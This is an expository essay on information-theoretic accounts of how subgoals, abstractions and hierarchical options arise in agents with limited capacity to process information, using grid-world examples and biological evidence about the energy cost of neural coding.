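# How limits on information processing can give agents subgoals, abstractions and hierarchies

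## How can an agent's use of information be measured, and why would it use less?

Animals, people and some machines carry out long tasks in parts. *What do You Want to do Today?* (van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, 2010) gives the example of a foraging bee that chooses a patch of flowers before it chooses a flower. Reaching the patch is a subgoal, an intermediate state that divides the task. On the way there, the bee can treat all the flowers in the patch as one destination, which is a simple abstraction. The two choices form a hierarchy, with the coarser one made first.

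An engineer can build this kind of organisation into a robot by hand. Researchers in several lines of work propose that it can also arise without a designer, because processing information uses resources and an agent that limits this use ends up behaving this way. Sander van Dijk, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, at the University of Hertfordshire, look for subgoals in the places where the information an agent needs about its goal changes. Tim Genewein, Daniel Braun and colleagues, in Tübingen, derive abstraction and hierarchy from limited capacity. Both groups start from the amount of information that passes from an agent's situation into its choice of action. They also supply an environment, a set of tasks and some architecture, which raises the question of how much of the resulting order comes from limiting information processing.

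### States, actions and utility

The usual test environment is a grid world, a floor plan of square cells in which a simulated agent moves one cell north, east, south or west at a time. The agent's state, W, is the cell it occupies, and its action, A, is the move it makes. Its policy, p(a|w), gives the probability of each action a in each state w. If the agent may have any of several goals, G, the policy also depends on the goal.

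Reaching the goal cell earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns nothing. The utility U(w,a) of an action is the reward the agent can expect from it and from the steps that follow, with later rewards counting for less. In *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, the doctoral thesis that brings together the Hertfordshire work, van Dijk (2013) multiplied rewards by 0.95 for each step of delay, so a move into the goal has utility 1 and a move that ends one step away from it has utility 0.95.

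Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, traditionally looks only for a policy with the highest expected utility, but many policies often tie. For example, an agent heading for the north-west corner of an empty room can go north first, go west first, or zigzag, all with the same expected utility. But these policies differ in how much the agent has to know about where it is.

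### Measuring information

An agent is trying to reach a goal in the middle of a corridor. It starts at the west end half the time and at the east end otherwise, and has to choose whether to walk east or west. Three quantities from information theory describe its situation.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. The end where the agent starts has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely moves has 2 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0 bits.

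Mutual information is the uncertainty about one variable that disappears, on average, when another becomes known:

I(W;A) = H(A) − H(A|W)

Here H(A|W) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the state is known. If the corridor agent always walks towards the goal, I(W;A) is 1 bit. If it does so nine times in ten, I(W;A) falls to 0.53 bits. It is zero for an agent that walks at random or always walks east, because neither agent's action depends on the state. A conditional version, I(X;Y|Z), measures how much learning X reduces an observer's uncertainty about Y when Z is already known. It can be larger than I(X;Y). For example, the goal's position may provide no information about the right move unless the agent's own position is also known.

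Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

A policy that goes east with probability 0.9 and west with probability 0.1 has a divergence of 0.53 bits from an even split. The even split has a divergence of 0.74 bits from that policy, so divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on which policy is compared with which. The figure of 0.53 appears twice because mutual information is the average divergence between what the agent does in each state and what it does overall. An agent therefore uses little information when it behaves much the same way in every state.

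### Trading utility against information

Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, begin with an agent that has some default distribution over actions and adapts it to the state it finds itself in. Adapting costs effort, which they measure by the divergence of the adapted policy from the default, and the agent has only so much effort to spend. They then look for the default that serves best on average over all states. It turns out to be the agent's own average behaviour, p(a), and with that default the average cost is exactly the mutual information. The problem becomes:

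maximise E[U] − I(W;A)/β

E[U] is expected utility, and β is the trade-off parameter: the larger it is, the less weight information use gets relative to utility. The Hertfordshire papers minimise I(W;A) − βE[U], which has the same solutions. At the start of information theory, Claude Shannon asked how far a message can be shortened before the errors become too serious. His problem also has the same solutions if lost utility takes the place of errors.

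The best policy has the form

p(a|w) = p(a) exp(βU(w,a)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) only makes the probabilities add up to one. In each state the agent takes its average behaviour and tilts it towards actions with high utility, more steeply as β grows. Suppose that in the corridor the right direction is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and set β at 2.2. The agent then goes the right way nine times in ten. After paying for its information it nets 0.73. Perfect accuracy would net 0.68, because the last tenth costs more than it earns, and ignoring the state would net 0.50.

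There is a circle in the solution, since the policy depends on the average behaviour p(a), which in turn depends on the policy. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm gets round it by alternation:

1. Guess p(a), for instance by making all actions equally likely.
2. Compute the policy in every state from the formula above.
3. Average those policies, weighting each state by how often it occurs, to get a new p(a).
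4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

An action that does fairly well in many states gains probability in step 3, and step 2 then makes it more likely in every state, including those where another action would be slightly better. In this way, broadly useful actions replace specialised ones when using information is heavily penalised. The initial guess must give every useful action some probability, because an action that starts at zero stays there.

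Genewein and colleagues note that the algorithm always reaches the optimum for a single decision with fixed utilities. A journey of many steps is harder because the utility of each move depends on the agent's later behaviour, which the algorithm is still working out. Van Dijk's version therefore recomputes the utilities in every round. Van Dijk had no proof that this version converges, but reported that it converges well in practice.

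As β goes to infinity, using information carries no penalty and the agent takes a best action in every state. The Hertfordshire researchers use this limit to find the least information that optimal behaviour requires, by choosing the policy that uses the least information among those that tie for highest utility. As β goes to zero, the agent responds identically in all states and I(W;A) falls to zero, though it still picks whichever blind response gives the highest utility. At exactly zero, utility would drop out of the Hertfordshire form of the problem, and any blind policy would do.

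Van Dijk compared optimal behaviour with behaviour that used almost no information on a rectangular grid with no inner walls, once with the goal in the north-west corner and once with it in the centre. Optimal behaviour needed 0.35 bits per move for the corner and 1.19 for the centre. With almost no information, the agent still achieved an expected utility of 0.67 for the corner by moving north and west at random until the walls guided it to the goal. For the centre it achieved 0.13, no better than a random walk. In the optimal policy for the corner, the agent had only one sensible move in cells in line with the goal, but north and west were equally good everywhere else. In all of those other cells it moved west with probability 5/8 and north with probability 3/8, so it never had to tell them apart. The walls make it possible to reach the corner with little information, and penalising information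 use leads the agent to exploit them. The figures also depend on van Dijk's assumption that the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, whereas an agent heading for a goal would spend more time in some cells than in others.

The exponential in the solution goes with natural logarithms, which measure information in nats, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. With β at 2.2, the penalty on information is 0.45 units of utility per nat, or 0.32 per bit. Anyone who plots information in bits and takes 1/β as the penalty per bit will overstate it by 44 per cent. Doubling every reward also changes behaviour exactly as doubling β would, so values of β from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same units of information and the same scale of utility.

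Genewein and colleagues use computation to explain why an agent might keep this divergence small. Suppose an agent draws candidate actions from its default and rejects them, poor ones more often, until it accepts one. The more strongly it favors good actions, the more candidates it has to draw, and the divergence sets a lower bound on that number. The corridor agent above would need 1.8 draws per decision on average. For living things, the more common explanation is that processing information uses energy.

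### The parsimony hypothesis

Van Dijk and colleagues assume that organisms that take in and process no more information than they need will outcompete ones that waste energy on the surplus, and that unused capacity will tend to disappear over evolutionary time. They call this the information parsimony hypothesis. In the thesis, van Dijk draws it as a curve of the best performance achievable at each level of cognitive burden. A species below the curve could perform better with the capacity it has, or equally well with less, and selection should push it towards the curve by either route.

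The organs that process information use a lot of energy. Van Dijk and colleagues cite estimates that a resting blowfly's retina uses 10 per cent of the fly's energy, and that the human brain uses 20 per cent of a person's. A later review, *The uniqueness of the human brain*, puts the human figure at 19 to 24 per cent of resting energy, compared with 9 to 13 per cent in chimpanzees. The human brain makes up only 2 per cent of the body's weight.

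*Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* (Niven, Anderson and Laughlin, 2007) provides the best evidence that carrying more information takes more energy. High energy use alone would not show this. The researchers recorded from the same type of light-sensitive cell in four species of fly and estimated its energy use from its electrical properties. In bright light, the cells of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* carried about 200 bits a second and those of a flesh fly more than 1,000. Energy use differed about 25-fold across the four species, so the high-capacity cells used several times more energy per bit. Within any one cell, however, energy use per bit fell as the cell worked harder, because roughly a fifth of its maximum energy use goes on staying ready to respond. A fly therefore saves more energy by having smaller cells than by leaving large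 ones idle. This fits the idea that evolution trims spare capacity, but it fits less well with the trade-off formula's assumption that energy use per bit is constant.

When food is scarce, mice can reduce the precision of their vision within a lifetime. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) fed male mice so little that they lost 15 per cent of their weight. Neurons in the visual cortex used 29 per cent less energy on the currents that excite them and fired as often as before, but their responses became less selective for the orientation of what the mouse saw, and the animals grew worse at fine visual discriminations. Extra leptin, a hormone that signals fat reserves, reversed the loss of precision. The result may not generalise to all mice, let alone all mammals, because the follow-up, *Sex-specific resilience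 of neocortex to food restriction*, found no significant change in energy use or precision in females.

Learning also reduces the energy a task takes. In *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026) measured glucose inside the neurons of mice running a maze. Consumption was highest on the first run and fell as the route became familiar. It rose again when the experimenters blocked the shortest path, although their calcium signal showed no significant change in overall neural activity. However, the experiment did not measure how much information the mice were using, and the later rise may reflect the energy used in rewiring.

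Blind cavefish, the favourite example of capacity lost through disuse, are weaker evidence for parsimony than their fame suggests. *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (2015) estimates that vision uses 15 per cent of resting metabolism in a one-gram fish of the sighted form, falling to 5 per cent at 8.5 grams. Losing sight would therefore save a young fish a meaningful amount of energy in a dark river with little food. That saving does not establish why the eyes were lost, because mutations that damage eyes do no harm in the dark and can accumulate without selection. In *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023) conclude that both processes most likely contributed, and that most tests looked for only one of them. They add that some of the selection may have acted on other traits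 that the same genes affect.

This evidence shows that nervous systems use resources to maintain information-processing capacity and sometimes reduce that capacity. Researchers disagree about whether mutual information between state and action is the right way to measure it.

### Two objections

Van Dijk's thesis takes up two objections to the hypothesis. One comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s and early 1960s, Fred Attneave and Horace Barlow proposed that the brain recodes sensory messages to remove redundancy, the part of a message that can be predicted from the rest. Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, withdrew much of this. About two million nerve fibres run from the human eyes to the brain, but the primary visual cortex has about a billion neurons. Later stages cannot add information about the scene, so spreading it over more cells must increase redundancy. Compressed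 codes also make it harder to learn how often something happens, because they spread each event over many shared cells. Learning this is easier with cells that respond to that event and little else.

Van Dijk replies that a parsimonious agent permanently discards irrelevant information, whereas removing redundancy is reversible, like zipping a file. Barlow draws the same distinction, between reversible and selective coding, and accepts that selective coding occurs in the senses. Van Dijk adds that if the brain stores whatever it keeps many times over, each retained bit takes more resources, which strengthens the case for discarding the rest. Van Dijk is right that evidence against redundancy reduction is not evidence against parsimony. But Barlow's broader point, that the best code depends on how the brain will use it, still partly applies, because an animal that will face new tasks has reason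 to keep information that is irrelevant to its current ones. In these models, the researcher chooses the tasks that determine which information is irrelevant.

The other objection is that evolution seems to push the senses as far as physics allows. A single photon can trigger a toad's light receptor, and a viper's heat organ responds to differences of 0.003 °C. The fly *Ormia ochracea* locates sounds to within two degrees using a delay of 1.5 microseconds between its ears. If evolution always maximised acuity, there would be no trade-off to study. Van Dijk answers that these animals are at one end of the trade-off, where sharp senses are worth the resources they use, and that evolution has also dulled or removed senses in many lineages, including moths that lost their hearing.

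That makes acute senses compatible with the hypothesis. But a list of remarkable senses, or of vanished ones, can hardly test it, because either kind can be explained after the fact. Measurements of the energy that sensing uses, like those from fly photoreceptors, are better evidence. A sensitive organ also shows only what an animal can detect. A toad might detect a single photon and not act on it, whereas I(W;A) measures how much of what an animal detects affects what it does.

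### Options and bottlenecks

Reinforcement learning had ways of dividing up a task before anyone penalized agents for using information. The standard building block is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). An option is a course of action lasting several steps, with its own policy and a rule for when to stop. For example, "go to the door" is an option that the agent can start anywhere in the room. The agent chooses each move based on where it is, and stops at the door. A higher-level policy chooses among options much as a simple agent chooses among single moves.

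A person or an algorithm has to choose which options an agent will have. One common method is to look for bottleneck states, such as doorways, through which many paths between regions must pass. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, gives picking up a key as another example, because it opens a region the agent could not otherwise enter. Most such methods treat the environment as a network, with states as points and possible moves as links, and search it for places that join one well-connected region to another. The algorithm then rewards the agent for reaching each bottleneck, and the agent learns an option that ends there. In an early alternative, described in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals* (McGovern and Barto, 2001), the agent looked for what several paths to a solution had in common.

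A search of the network finds a doorway whether or not the agent ever has a reason to go through it. In *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*, Van Dijk and Polani (2011) instead proposed keeping the environment fixed, giving the agent many possible goals, and measuring how much it needs to know about its current goal in each state.

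## How much must an agent know about its goal to choose its next action?

To measure this, van Dijk gives the agent a family of tasks that have the same states, actions and rules for how actions change the state, and differ only in their rewards. The main example is a grid world of several rooms in which every open cell is equally likely to be the goal. Each step brings a reward of −1, except the step into the goal cell, which brings 0, so the best policies take the shortest paths. A goal in this sense is only a label on a reward function and doesn't have to be a place. It could also be to keep away from some location or to gather more food.

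The policy is now p(a|w,g), and the amount of goal information in a choice of action is

I(G;A|W) = H(A|W) − H(A|W,G)

Once we know the agent's cell, we can measure how much knowing its goal helps to predict its next move. Relevant goal information is the smallest value this measure can take while the agent's expected utility stays at or above a chosen level.

### Deriving the policy

As with a single task, the problem becomes one of minimising information minus weighted utility:

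minimise I(G;A|W) − βE[U]

Written out, the information term is

I(G;A|W) = Σ p(w,g) p(a|w,g) log [p(a|w,g)/p(a|w)]

where p(a|w) is what the agent does in cell w on average over its goals. Hold the utilities fixed for the moment, and slightly raise the probability of one action, in one cell, for one goal. The total then changes at the rate

p(w,g) { log [p(a|w,g)/p(a|w)] − βU(w,g,a) }

(Raising that probability also raises p(a|w), but the extra terms cancel.) At the best policy this rate has to be the same for every action the agent might take, because otherwise it could do better by shifting some probability from one action to another. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving gives

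p(a|w,g) = p(a|w) exp(βU(w,g,a)) / Z(w,g)

The minus sign before β in the thesis is an error here. Minimising van Dijk's expression gives a plus sign, and a minus sign would make the agent prefer its worst actions. The alternating algorithm from the single-task case finds the solution.

The default is now what the agent usually does in its current cell, averaged over its goals, rather than its average behaviour over all cells. The agent departs from this default only as far as the gain in utility justifies. *InfoBot* (2019) applies the same idea to neural networks. The network converts the goal into an internal code before it chooses an action, and training penalises the code for diverging from a distribution that does not depend on the goal. This penalty is an upper bound on I(G;A|W), so the network falls back on default behaviour unless using the goal adds enough reward to outweigh the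 penalty.

### One bit instead of nine

However many goals there are, a single action can carry only so much information about them:

I(G;A|W) ≤ H(A|W) ≤ log₂|A|

Here |A| is the number of actions. With four actions, the limit is 2 bits, even if the agent has a million possible goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that a similar limit applies to whole trajectories. The variety of behaviours, not the variety of goals, caps how much a trajectory can reveal about the agent's goal. An observer cannot distinguish goals that lead to the same behaviour, and an agent that ignores its goal reveals nothing about it.

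In van Dijk's multi-room world, identifying the goal takes 9.4 bits, equivalent to choosing among roughly 675 equally likely cells. Optimal behaviour needs only 1.06 bits of goal information per move on average, about half the maximum possible, partly because of the layout of the rooms. Van Dijk and colleagues mapped the requirement cell by cell in a six-room world and found it highest near the centre, where the goal could be in any direction. In remote cells, most goals lie in the same direction, so the agent rarely has to depart from its usual move. The requirement is also lower beside a wall or in a doorway, because fewer moves are useful there.

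Each decision requires only the 1.06 bits, but the agent must still store the full 9.4 bits somewhere because it needs different parts of the goal description at different points. The lower figure therefore reduces only the working memory used to choose actions. The permanent store that holds the full description is simply an assumption of the model.

An agent that accepts slightly worse performance needs much less information about its goal. In the six-room world, about half the goal information required for optimal behaviour was enough to achieve close to 90 per cent of the best utility. That simulation gave a reward of 1 at the goal, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, whereas the 1.06-bit figure comes from a larger building with a reward of −1 per step. The two results therefore don't show that half a bit is enough for 90 per cent of the best performance in the larger building.

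In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) call a compressed description of the goal action-sufficient if, once the state and the description are known, knowing the full goal doesn't improve a prediction of the best action. Their simplest example is a number line with a goal either one step to the left or one step to the right. Both goals are equally far away, so the agent can compute the correct utility from distance alone but can't choose which way to move. They also built a 4×4 grid in which an agent had to pick up and move cubes. Descriptions that kept only the direction of the target along each axis tended to work well, even though they left out how far away it was. Descriptions that kept only the distances did worse, even though they contained everything needed to compute utility. An agent therefore needs different information to choose an action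 than to judge its prospects, and I(G;A|W) measures only the information it needs to choose an action.

Distant goals also tend to carry less information about the next action than near ones. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, study policies trained on recorded behaviour, where a state from later in the recording serves as the goal. They prove that if the recorded agent acts on its current state alone, a more distant goal state never carries more information about the present action than a nearer one. It often carries less, because different routes can lead to the same state. For example, a robot can put three objects in place in up to six orders, and the final arrangement doesn't reveal which object it moved first.

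In their experiments, networks that learned by imitation with distant goals became worse at reaching nearby ones, and their actions responded less to changes in the goal and more to changes in the state. The researchers measured these responses directly rather than measuring mutual information. The optimal policy above would avoid this problem because it uses goal information in any cell where the gain in utility is large enough. The networks instead remained less sensitive to the goal even when it was nearby, which made them worse at reaching it.

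### Choosing among equally good moves

Suppose that half of an agent's possible goals lie due north of it and half lie to the north-east. On an open grid, north is a best move for every goal, while east is a best move only for the north-east goals. An agent that chooses evenly among its best moves goes north three times in four and east otherwise, so the entropy of its move is 0.81 bits. Once the goal is known, the entropy is 0 bits for a northern goal and 1 bit for a north-eastern one, or 0.5 on average. The move therefore carries about 0.31 bits about the goal. It would carry a full bit if the agent went east whenever east was a best move, and none if the agent always went north. All three policies produce equally short paths, so an agent that minimises goal information will go north.

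Repeating this across a whole building produces preferred routes. Van Dijk calculated how often an agent would occupy each cell under the optimal policy that uses the least goal information, and found a lattice of favoured cells in line with the doorways. For comparison, van Dijk did the same for an agent that chose among its best moves with equal probability, and attributed the lattice to the informational constraint. The constrained agent behaves as similarly as it can for different goals, so journeys to different places share stretches of path. Van Dijk calls this "ritualised behaviour".

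This result depends a good deal on the grid. At full performance the constraint can only choose among equally good routes, and a grid with four moves has many of them. In continuous space the shortest path across an open room is a single straight line. Van Dijk concedes that the preferred routes would then disappear for a strictly optimal agent, which would also need infinite information to select its exact heading. Van Dijk replies that animals rarely need to be perfect, and that an agent has a choice again once a slightly longer path is good enough. That seems right to me about animals, but it relies on imperfect agents, whereas van Dijk demonstrated the effect with optimal agents on a grid.

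*A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens when an agent can accept worse performance in order to process less information. It adds the length of a route to the information the agent processes about its state along the way. As information gets more weight in this sum, longer but simpler routes can have a lower total than shorter, more complicated ones. Information limits can then change the length of the route an agent takes, as well as its choice among equally short routes.

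An agent that goes north for as long as north suits every goal also commits itself later. Planning researchers call this a least-commitment strategy, and usually have to design it in. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that if the goal changes halfway, the agent is more likely to have been on a good path to the new one. In their six-room world, goal information peaked at cells where the lines between different doorways cross, because the agent can't put off choosing a room any longer there. Delay can be dangerous, as when a driver steers into a corner at the last moment, and the model avoids this only if the reward function includes the danger.

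Mutual information is symmetric, so I(G;A|W) also measures how much an observer who knows the agent's policy learns about its goal, on average, from seeing one move in a known cell. An agent that uses less goal information therefore hides its intentions, even when no one is watching. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, tested this in practice by training an agent, Alice, on a 5×5 grid with the goal in either the top left or the top right corner. With a penalty on I(G;A|W), Alice went up until she had to turn, and still took a shortest path. With a bonus for the same quantity, she went left or right at the start, so her first move revealed the goal.

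A second agent, Bob, then had to work out the goal by watching Alice. Bob took about 30 per cent longer to reach it when Alice had learned to hide it than when she had learned to share it. In a second game, Alice could collect a master key that opened both doors, but she had to walk further to get it. In about half of the runs that trained her to hide her goal, she learned to take this detour, so the penalty could make her give up some reward to keep her goal hidden.

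An agent that reveals little about its goal per move, on average, can still reveal it over a whole journey, for example by walking to the goal and stopping there. A high value of the measure also doesn't show that the agent is succeeding. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that swapping the outcomes of different goals, so that pursuing each one brings about another, makes every attempt fail without changing the information in the trajectory. The utility requirement has to rule out such failures.

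### Exchanging state information for goal information

Information about the state can be expensive too. Van Dijk puts both kinds into one problem:

minimise αI(W;A|G) + (1−α)I(G;A|W) − βE[U]

The weight α runs from 0, where only goal information carries a penalty, to 1, where only state information does. The same derivation as before gives

p(a|w,g) ∝ p(a|g)^α p(a|w)^(1−α) exp(βU(w,g,a))

The agent now blends two habits, what it usually does for this goal wherever it is and what it usually does in this cell whatever its goal. (The thesis prints the two exponents the wrong way round, as well as the wrong sign before β. Setting α to 0 should give back the earlier formula, and with the printed exponents it doesn't.)

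An agent can use information about its goal in place of information about its position, or the reverse, as two extreme cases show. The first agent picks a compass bearing to suit its goal and follows it without checking where it is, so it may miss the goal. Archer and colleagues study policies of this kind and note that one bearing can serve several goals if they lie along the way. The second agent doesn't know its goal, so it walks a fixed circuit through every cell until it happens on the right one. It needs to know its position at every step and will usually take far too long.

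In a simulation of six rooms, van Dijk found a range of such trade-offs between these extremes. At a given level of performance below the best, an agent with more precise information about its state could use less about its goal, and the reverse. At the best level, this trade-off disappeared. Van Dijk explains that relevant information is by definition the minimum needed for the required performance, so an optimal agent must obtain it however much processing that takes. An agent that is allowed some mistakes can choose whether they come from knowing less about its state or less about its goal.

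The explanation is incomplete, since it treats each minimum separately and the same policy may not reach both. Suppose an agent starts in one of two neighbouring cells, one west and one east, and has one of two goals, one due north of the eastern cell and the other due east of both cells. All four combinations are equally likely. The agent has a choice only when it starts in the western cell with the northern goal, where north and east are equally good moves. If it goes north there, its moves depend only on its goal, so it uses 1 bit of goal information and no state information. If it goes east, it uses half a bit of each. Both policies are optimal, so when routes tie, an agent can use less of one kind of information by using more of the other, even at full performance. The clean cut-off that van Dijk reports is at most a property of the rooms in that simulation.

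## Which states count as subgoals on this account?

Van Dijk and colleagues define a subgoal as a state where an agent's actions begin to depend on a part of the goal that it had not taken into account before. In their six-room world, they found two cells that required the same amount of goal information, which was among the highest of any cell. Much more of that information was new in the cell in front of a doorway, whereas the agent had already been using it for some time when it reached the other cell.

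### New and old goal information

Let E be the agent's history, meaning every state it has visited and every action it has taken before the present one. Van Dijk defines the new goal information in a state w as

I(G;A|E,w)

This is how much the present action reveals about the goal to an observer who has watched the whole journey. It is zero if the agent, having come this way, would now do the same thing for every goal it might still have. Old goal information swaps the action and the history:

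I(G;E|A,w)

This is how much an observer can learn about the goal from the agent's journey if they already know where the agent is and what it is doing now. It includes only information that guided the agent's earlier choices but doesn't guide its present one, because the present action already reveals any information that guides it.

The observer serves only to count bits. Van Dijk is interested in the working memory that the agent fills from its permanent store of goal information. New goal information is the minimum the agent must load into this memory when it arrives at w. Old goal information is what it could clear to make room.

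The chain rule of information theory connects the two quantities:

I(G;E|w) + I(G;A|E,w) = I(G;A|w) + I(G;E|A,w)

Both sides give the total information that the history and current action provide about the goal of an agent at w, one counting the history first and the other the action first. New goal information therefore exceeds old goal information in exactly those states where the current action alone provides more information about the goal than the whole history before it.

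The new goal information at each step of a journey adds up to everything the journey reveals about the goal. If an agent always walks to its goal and stops there, and stopping counts as an action, the total is the full entropy of the goal. In the large building, that is 9.4 bits, whatever route the agent prefers. Limiting the use of information cannot lower this total for a successful agent, but it can change where along the route the information is revealed.

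Van Dijk and colleagues conditioned their earlier version of the measure on past actions alone and averaged it over sequences of up to five steps. Leaving out past states makes little difference on a grid where every move succeeds, because the present cell and the list of past moves together determine every cell the agent has visited. The short sequences matter more because an agent that set out at most five steps ago has revealed little about its goal, so more of the goal information it uses counts as new.

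### Estimating the two quantities

The number of possible histories grows too quickly for an exact calculation, so van Dijk estimates both quantities from simulated journeys. Each journey has a randomly drawn goal, and the program keeps track of what an observer would believe about that goal. All goals start out equally likely. After each action, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every goal by the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted this way:

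p(g|e_k) ∝ p(a_k|w_k,g) p(g|e_{k−1})

Here e_k is the history up to and including step k. The rules for how actions change the state don't appear, because they are the same for every goal and cancel out.

The agent in the previous section has half its possible goals due north and half to the north-east. Assume that it chooses evenly among its best moves. If it goes north, the probability of a northern goal rises from 1/2 to 2/3, since it always goes north for those goals but only half the time for the others. If it goes east, that probability falls to zero. A move north, which happens three times in four, leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about which group the goal is in, and a move east leaves none. The average is 0.69 bits, down from 1 bit before the move, so the first move gives 0.31 bits of information about the goal's group. This matches the figure in the previous section, which was calculated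 from uncertainty about the move rather than the goal.

To estimate new goal information in a cell, van Dijk compares the observer's uncertainty just before and just after the agent acts there, averaged over many journeys. The uncertainty comes from the probability that the observer assigns to the goal the agent actually has: averaging −log p over the samples gives the entropy. (The formula in the thesis also sums the logarithms over all goals without weighting them. That would give an infinite answer as soon as the agent's moves had ruled out a single goal.)

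Measuring old goal information requires a different starting point. The comparison is between an observer who knows only the present cell and action and one who also knows the journey. The less informed observer can't treat all goals as equally likely, because an agent's presence in a cell is already evidence about where it is going. Few agents walk into a remote corner unless their goal is nearby. This observer must therefore estimate the probability of each goal from how often it occurs among all the journeys that include that action in that cell.

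### Two bridges and two houses

A small example can be worked out exactly. A traveller's goal names one of two bridges and one of two houses. The four combinations are equally likely, so the goal has an entropy of 2 bits. The journey begins at a fork, with one road to each bridge. The roads from the two bridges meet again at a crossroads, and from there one road leads to each house. The traveller earns a reward on the bridge for crossing the named one, and another on reaching the named house. The state is the traveller's location and nothing else. (The first reward has to come on the bridge. If the traveller received it at the house, it would depend on the past, which the location does not record.)

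| Location | New goal information | Old goal information |
|---|---|---|
| First fork | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Either bridge | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Crossroads | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Road to either house | 0 bits | 1 bit |

At the fork, the traveller's choice of road reveals which bridge the goal specifies, and old goal information is zero because there is no history yet. On the bridge, the traveller has only one sensible move, so that move reveals nothing new about the goal. Old goal information is zero there too, even though the traveller no longer needs to know which bridge to take, because an observer who knows that the traveller is on the north bridge can tell which bridge the goal specifies without the history.

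Everyone passes through the crossroads, so being there doesn't reveal which bridge a traveller took. The history reveals the bridge but the choice of house doesn't, so there is 1 bit of old goal information. The choice of house adds 1 bit of new goal information. On the last road, the location reveals the house, but only the history reveals the bridge, so old goal information stays at 1 bit until the journey ends.

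The new bits come in where the traveller makes its two decisions, and they add up to the 2 bits of the goal. The measure of old goal information is cumulative and does not mark a moment in the same way. The traveller could forget the bridge as soon as it had taken the right road from the fork, but the measure first includes the outdated bit at the crossroads and still includes it at every later step. This is consistent with Van Dijk's description of the quantity as information that was available "at some point" in the past.

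The stock of old goal information also depends on the road map. Suppose that each bridge led to its own crossroads, with its own pair of roads to the houses. The traveller would make the same two decisions and stop needing the same bit at the same point, but its location would always reveal which bridge it had taken, so old goal information would be zero for the whole journey. The measure therefore rises where routes rejoin, which may be well after the agent could have dropped the information.

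### Doorways and crossings

In the six-room world, van Dijk found that both new and old goal information were high around the doorways. In the thesis, van Dijk explains this with an agent heading for a goal in the next room. Until the agent leaves the first room, it needs to know only that the goal is elsewhere and which doorway leads there. In the doorway it can discard that knowledge, and when it enters the next room it has to take in the goal's position there.

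This fits the new information well if "around" the doorways means the cells on either side. An agent that walks into a one-cell doorway on its way elsewhere always leaves by the far side, so its move there gives no new information.

The account of old information is less convincing, because the formula excludes anything that the present action also reveals. When an agent steps out of a doorway into the next room, that action shows that its goal is not behind it. This fact therefore can't count as old information in the doorway, although van Dijk describes the agent as discarding it. The old information there must be something else that the route has revealed, such as which of several rooms further on the agent is heading for.

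Both maps also weight the information in each cell by how often the agent occupies it, to show how much the cell contributes to the overall average. Cells near doorways get more visits than most, so they would stand out somewhat even if each visit involved no more information than a visit elsewhere. Van Dijk and colleagues defined their earlier map without this weighting and still reported the largest changes at doorways and corners, so the finding about new information doesn't depend on the weighting alone. They had no map of old information.

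Away from the doorways, new goal information also peaked at the crossings, the cells where the lines between different doorways intersect, but old goal information did not. The weighting cannot explain this difference, since it multiplies both quantities in a cell by the same number. On van Dijk's reading, an agent at a crossing keeps the goal information it has been using and adds to it, whereas an agent at a doorway replaces old goal information with new. The thesis therefore distinguishes doorways, the kind of subgoal that reinforcement learning researchers already looked for, from crossings, an additional kind that shows up only in measurements of goal information.

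The crossings are also better evidence than the doorways that limiting information shapes behaviour. The walls force any agent that takes shortest paths through the doorways, whether or not it economises on information. The agent has to choose a doorway at a crossing only because it put off the choice earlier. If it had broken ties at random instead, some of its earlier moves would have partly revealed which doorway it was heading for, leaving less information to take in at the crossing. Like the preferred routes, this effect depends on there being ties to break.

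Van Dijk suggests that the peaks in old information could be related to experiments in which people forget things when they walk through a door, but the amount of outdated information an agent holds does not show when the agent discards it.

### From subgoals to options

Van Dijk and Polani treat the states where an agent takes in new information about its goal as subgoals for a particular class of tasks, and use them to build a hierarchical policy out of options automatically. Options work well here because the agent has to consult its goal only when it chooses an option and when that option ends. If options end where the agent would take in new goal information anyway, it loses little by ignoring its goal in between.

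In the example of the bridges, four options are enough. Two lead from the fork to the crossroads, one over each bridge, and the other two lead from the crossroads to the houses. The traveller makes two choices per journey, and each uses 1 bit. Sutton and colleagues also count single actions as options, so an agent can mix them with longer options.

A subgoal determines where an option ends and, once the agent has worked out the best way to reach the subgoal, which moves make up the option. It does not specify where the agent may start the option. In *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, Şimşek and Barto (2008) let each option start from any of a fixed number of states nearest to its subgoal. The option ended when the agent reached the subgoal or left that set of states.

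We have to test whether options built from a map of information are useful, because the map itself does not show this. Şimşek and Barto's experiments illustrate what such a test involves, although they found their subgoals with a different method.

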